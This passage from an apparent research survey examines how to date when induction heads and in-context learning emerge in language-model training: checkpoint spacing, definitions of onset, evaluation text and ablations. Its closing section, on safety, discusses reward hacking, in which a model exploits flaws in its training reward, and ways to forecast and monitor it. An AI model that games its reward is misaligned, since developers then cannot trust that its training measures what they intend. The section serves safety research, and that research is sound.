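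These findings can be reconciled with the claim that repetition changes only the slope. Suppose the prefix-matching score starts to rise at step 1,000 in two models, but rises twice as fast in the one trained with more repetition. If that model reaches a score of 0.5 at step 1,500, the other reaches it at step 2,000. Dating emergence by the start of the rise gives both models the same date, but using a fixed threshold, which is closer to how Zucchet and colleagues measured it, gives the model with more repetition an earlier date. The token-loss difference jumps only once heads copy well, so the date of that jump should depend on the slope too.

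### Adding text that can be copied

Extra practice at copying might improve few-shot learning if copying were a bottleneck for it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At the start of training, half of the natural texts had such a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size received the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

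In the two smaller sizes, the strongest induction heads were in earlier layers when the training data included the snippets, about three layers earlier at 0.13 billion parameters and two layers earlier at 0.5 billion. Sabry and Belz describe this as induction emerging earlier, but they measured the heads only at the end of training, so their results can't show whether the snippets made the jump come sooner. At 1 billion parameters the pattern reversed, and the model trained on natural text alone had the earlier and stronger peaks. This fits poorly with their summary that the snippets reliably increase induction activity.

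Training on the snippets did not make the models better at learning from examples. Average scores on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks were almost the same with and without them. On 19 simpler tasks, which included choosing an item from a list and capitalising words, the 1-billion-parameter model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone. The snippets also raised the loss on natural text by 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest. Some of the poorer few-shot performance may therefore come from training on less natural text.

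Sabry and Belz also disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the largest model trained on natural text, this lowered the average score on the 19 tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they disabled random heads. In the model trained on repeated snippets, it lowered the score by 14.5%. They conclude that training on repeated snippets spread copying over more heads without making the tasks depend more on copying. However, the ablations did not exclude function-vector heads, which may account for some of the drop.

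## How to date in-context learning from training curves

The jump in the token-loss difference is a fair guide to when a model starts to copy, but dating any other use of context takes more care. The date depends on when researchers saved the model, which point on the curve they count as the onset, what text they tested on and which ability they measured.

### Checkpoint spacing

Olsson and colleagues saved their large models at step 32 and at each doubling after that. Step 2,048 came after 2.15 billion training tokens and step 4,096 after about 4.3 billion, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contained a single checkpoint. If the score is low at 2.15 billion tokens and high at 4.3 billion, the jump may have taken the whole interval or only a small part of it. The timing is even less precise for the two largest models. They processed more tokens per step after step 2,048, so their next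 checkpoint came later than 4.3 billion tokens and may have fallen after the window.

The evidence that the jump is abrupt comes mainly from the small models. Their checkpoints were about 50 million tokens apart, so a jump lasting 2 billion tokens spans about 40 checkpoints.

Saving checkpoints at steps that double each time reduces storage but leaves every date uncertain by up to a factor of two. A Pythia run of 143,000 steps needs 18 checkpoints on this schedule and 1,430 if one is saved every 100 steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives an equation for when induction heads form, so researchers can save often around the predicted jump and rarely elsewhere. For Pythia's settings, the equation predicts that induction heads begin to form near step 390, and the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600 in two runs by Şahin and colleagues with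 similar settings. Saving every 100 steps up to step 2,000 would give 20 checkpoints, most of them between steps 390 and 1,600, where the doubling schedule has only two, at steps 512 and 1,024. Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks started to rise only around step 3,000 in those two runs, so dating that ability requires frequent checkpoints past step 2,000.

### Three definitions of onset

Even with frequent checkpoints, a gradual rise has no single starting date. Suppose the token-loss difference rises as follows and then stays at 0.40 nats.

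| Training tokens (billions) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-loss difference (nats) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The next table shows the onset dated in three ways, first using all the checkpoints and then using only those at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens.

| Definition of onset | All checkpoints | Doubling checkpoints |
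|---|---|---|
| First rise of more than 0.02 nats above the baseline | 1.5 billion | 2 billion |
| Half of the final rise, by interpolation | 2.8 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Steepest slope | 3 to 3.5 billion | 2 to 4 billion |

The dates differ by a factor of two even though they come from the same curve. If one researcher dates copying by its steepest slope and another dates few-shot learning by its first rise, few-shot learning will seem to come first even when the two curves are identical. Comparing when two abilities emerge therefore requires dating both by the same definition.

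A weakness of using the first rise is that the date depends on the threshold, which has to be higher than the noise between checkpoints. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 nats moves the date from 1.5 to 2 billion tokens.

Dating the onset to the point where the curve has completed half of its final rise is less sensitive to noise and checkpoint spacing, but this point can't be calculated until the curve has levelled off. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising until the end of training. If accuracy climbs from 10% to 30%, the halfway point is 20%, but if training continues until accuracy reaches 50%, the halfway point becomes 30% and the onset moves later.

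The point where a training curve is steepest depends on whether training time is plotted on a linear or logarithmic axis. If an ability improves by the same amount with every billion tokens, its curve has no steepest point on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis, which is common for training curves, its slope keeps increasing until the end of training.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use the point where the curve accelerates most. For a quantity f measured at intervals of Δ, this is the time t with the largest value of

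[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In the example, this happens at 3 billion tokens, where the gain per interval increases from 0.05 to 0.10 nats. The formula needs no threshold or final value, but it compares differences between neighbouring checkpoints, so a single noisy measurement can shift the date.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that, with a fixed amount of compute, final loss does not consistently improve as induction heads emerge earlier, so an early date is not a sign of a better training run.

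### What a bump in the loss curve can show

A new ability lowers the average loss by the share of tokens it helps predict, multiplied by the average improvement on those tokens. An ability that improves the loss by 2 nats on each token it helps predict must help with one token in 40 to lower the average by 0.05 nats. Copying easily meets this condition, but arithmetic does not. If the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, going from a random guess among ten digits to certainty about the right one lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002 nats.

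A bump is therefore good evidence of a change that affects a lot of text, but it does not show what changed. Barez and colleagues point out that a curve without a bump is not evidence that nothing has changed. They describe tests of a single ability as more sensitive than the loss curve, and give the 2022 score as an example. However, that score is an average over many kinds of token, so it also misses rare abilities.

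Even the loss on a single token can hide abrupt changes, because predicting the token may require several skills learned at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA to separate these skills. It splits the change in weights between two checkpoints into movements along a set of directions, and estimates how much each movement changed the loss on each example. If an example's loss falls by 2 nats per unit of movement in some direction, and the weights move 0.1 units that way, the movement accounts for a fall of about 0.2 nats. POLCA then groups examples whose losses change at the same time along the same direction.

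Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions, while grouping them with POLCA also picked out the examples that required carrying. POLCA finds groups without a predefined test, but researchers still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

### Several changes within one few-shot task

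A test of a single few-shot task can also mix several abilities. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model, followed by a small classifier, on a problem that copying cannot solve. Each prompt contains four labeled items, followed by an unlabeled item that is not among them. Three tasks assign different labels to the same items, and each prompt uses only one task. The model must therefore infer the task to label the last item correctly.

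With one attention head per layer, the model developed three circuits in succession:

1. **The new item alone.** The model ignores the examples and picks one of the labels it has learned for the new item. Accuracy levels off at 30–40%, about what guessing among three tasks would give.
2. **The labels.** The model also attends to the labels in the examples, but does not connect them with their items. Accuracy rises to about 75%.
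3. **The pairs.** The first layer combines each item with its label, and the second layer uses these pairs to identify the task. Accuracy reaches 100%.

To explain how labels alone can help, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks and K items, in which each item has its own label. The model has two candidate answers for the new item. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the model can rule it out. This happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess, so the expected accuracy is

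4/(K − 1) + ½ × [1 − 4/(K − 1)]

With 8 items this gives 79%, and with 32 items 56%. Models restricted to this circuit came very close to the predicted accuracies.

In this experiment, when the model starts to learn from examples depends on what counts as learning. It starts to use the labels in the second stage but connects them with their items only in the third. Shuffling the labels among the examples helps distinguish these two abilities, because a model that doesn't use the pairing can still do well on the shuffled prompts. Accuracy on these prompts rose when the second circuit formed.

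When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, without clear stages. One head specialised in the new item while the other developed the circuit for pairs. But measurements of attention still changed abruptly, and around step 30,000 the second head showed the label-only pattern. The way a model solves a task can therefore change suddenly even when its accuracy curve is smooth.

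Barez and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and only their combined effect produced a sharp transition. The shape of a performance curve is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly the model's components formed.

The model in *Beyond Induction Heads* is tiny and was trained only on this task, so its three stages may not occur in a language model. Minegishi and colleagues also examined GPT-2 XL, an already trained language model with 48 layers, on film reviews. Attention from the labels to the reviews was strongest in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was higher in middle and later layers. This pattern resembles the third circuit, but we can't tell from a trained model whether the other two came first.

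### The effect of the evaluation text

The size of the jump depends on how the share of copyable tokens differs between positions 50 and 500. Code repeats variable names and fixed phrases such as "public static void", novels repeat characters' names, and tables may repeat almost the same row many times. As an example with invented shares, suppose that learning to copy lowers the loss on copyable tokens by 2 nats and changes nothing else.

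| Text | Copyable at position 50 | Copyable at position 500 | Jump in the token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 5% | 20% | 0.3 nats |
| Computer code | 20% | 60% | 0.8 nats |
| Table of similar rows | 70% | 80% | 0.2 nats |

The most repetitive text has the smallest jump, because copying already helps at position 50. In a test set of novels and code, raising the share of code from 10% to 40% would increase the jump from 0.35 to 0.5 nats, even if the model stayed the same.

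The choice of text can also change the date. If the onset is the first rise of 0.05 nats, copying has to lower the loss by 0.33 nats per copyable token to reach it in novels, but only by 0.13 nats in code, so the same model would seem to start copying earlier in code. Using half of the final rise as the onset avoids this problem if copying improves at the same rate in both kinds of text, although a model may learn to copy variable names before surnames.

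Boilerplate can affect the score through copying or memorisation. Menus and page headers that recur within a document give the model more to copy. A licence notice at the top of a code file usually appears only once in that file but in thousands of others, so a model can memorise it. If the notice covers position 50 but not position 500, memorising it lowers the early loss and so reduces the token-loss difference. The model memorises the notice during training, so using the same test texts for every checkpoint does not prevent this.

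Şahin and colleagues reported a copyable share of 31.7% for the Pile but did not break it down by type of text. This share is about five times what Arora and colleagues counted in the same collection under a narrower rule, so a copyable share is meaningful only with its counting rule and context length. Olsson and colleagues also saw the jump in models they trained only on books, so it does not require code.

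The training text matters too, and changing it can alter the model itself. In a comment on the 2022 work, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with contexts of only four tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that even 16 tokens were too few on web text. Lieberum suggested that the minimum context length depends on how useful induction is for the data, which would explain the difference.

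### A protocol for dating an ability

Separate measurements can rule out most of these errors. The first is the absolute loss at positions 50 and 500, measured on the same texts at every checkpoint. Without it, a researcher could mistake worse predictions at position 50 for better use of context, or miss an improvement that is equal at both positions.

Researchers should then calculate the token-loss difference separately for copyable and non-copyable positions, to avoid mistaking a gain in copying for a general gain from context. They should also report the copyable share at each position, so that others can tell whether a different test set would have given a different jump.

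Finding when few-shot learning emerges requires few-shot tests. Prompts with no examples and prompts with shuffled answers help to distinguish what the model learns from the examples and what it already knew. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) separates the two particularly well by giving two classes of items arbitrary labels, which the model cannot know from training. Llama-2-7B answered 66.9% correctly when the examples had the right labels, 36.3% when the labels were swapped, and 49.2% without examples. The difference must therefore come from the prompt.

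Running each test with and without the target answer among the examples helps detect label copying. Excluding the target reduced the accuracy of Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model from 23.9% to 0% at matching musicians with one of four instruments, and from 11.9% to 0.3% at giving the second letter of a word as a capital. The letter task has 27 possible answers, but the four most common make up 59.7% of cases, so the right answer often appears among the examples. Averaged over training, the gap between the two conditions was 4.7 percentage points for the ordinary model and 0.8 for HAPAX.

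Tasks in which almost every question has a different answer, such as translation, are best for dating in-context learning, because excluding the target introduces its own bias. It also helps to record the probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy, because accuracy can jump when that probability slowly rises past the probability of a competing answer.

Head scores can show when a possible mechanism appears, if researchers also test the behaviour it should produce. Şahin and colleagues penalised prefix-matching attention and found that a model can copy without a high prefix-matching score. Using a different measure of attention, He and Hu found the reverse, a high score without the expected behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a reward for attending differently when the labels in the examples changed, and their measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its maximum of 1.414.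 But on a question-answering test, the model did 1 percentage point worse with correct examples than with mismatched ones. Its attention had shifted largely to formatting and the body of the examples, not to the labels.

On the test with arbitrary labels, the model still learned from examples. It scored 69.2% with correct examples and 34.0% with swapped ones, a larger gap than before the fine-tuning. The question-answering test was harder, and the other fine-tuned models also had a gap near zero on it. The experiment shows that even a very large change in attention can fail to improve performance on a given task.

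Finally, two abilities may appear together only because both depend on something else, so researchers must change the training itself to show that one development causes another. They also need a control, such as Şahin and colleagues' run with random masking. Repeating the runs from different random starting weights helps them avoid mistaking an accident of one run for a general order of events. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in such repetitions, but that some runs differ substantially.

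### Loss bumps as a safety warning

Olsson and colleagues saw abrupt changes as a safety concern, because a dangerous ability that develops suddenly leaves little time to prepare. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward that guides its training. They hoped that studying one phase change would yield lessons for others. If unwanted abilities also produced bumps in the loss curve, developers could pause to investigate whenever they saw a bump.

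Later evidence undermines most of the case for using the loss curve this way. The best-known bump came mostly from copying, which affects a large share of ordinary text. An ability to help with a dangerous chemical synthesis would affect very little of that text, so it could develop without visibly changing the curve.

Tests of specific abilities are more promising because they don't depend on how often the ability matters in ordinary text. An arithmetic test, for example, can include a thousand sums even if sums are rare on web pages. Barez and colleagues propose measuring a chosen ability or internal mechanism at each checkpoint and setting an acceptable level in advance. If the model exceeds that level, developers would change the training or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test again. According to the survey, no published system does all of this at scale.

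Measuring a mechanism could give earlier warning of a new ability than testing behaviour. The survey cites work in which the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly. But in nearly all such studies, researchers identified the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. The local learning coefficient can mark stages of training without a test for a particular ability, but researchers have so far matched those stages to known events only after training. During a real run, developers would have to recognise the early signs without knowing what will follow.

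Some forecasts address unwanted behaviour directly. Barez and colleagues describe a method that predicts reward hacking from measurements such as the diversity of a model's outputs and the uncertainty of the reward model. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.82, so it would rank a case that leads to reward hacking above one that does not about 82% of the time. This could help developers decide which checkpoints to examine, but it would produce many false alarms if reward hacking were rare.

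Copying is easier to forecast because the equation for induction heads uses only settings known before training starts. But researchers could derive the equation only because they already knew what to measure and had many models in which the heads had formed. For most dangerous abilities, developers would want a warning before any of their models had the ability.
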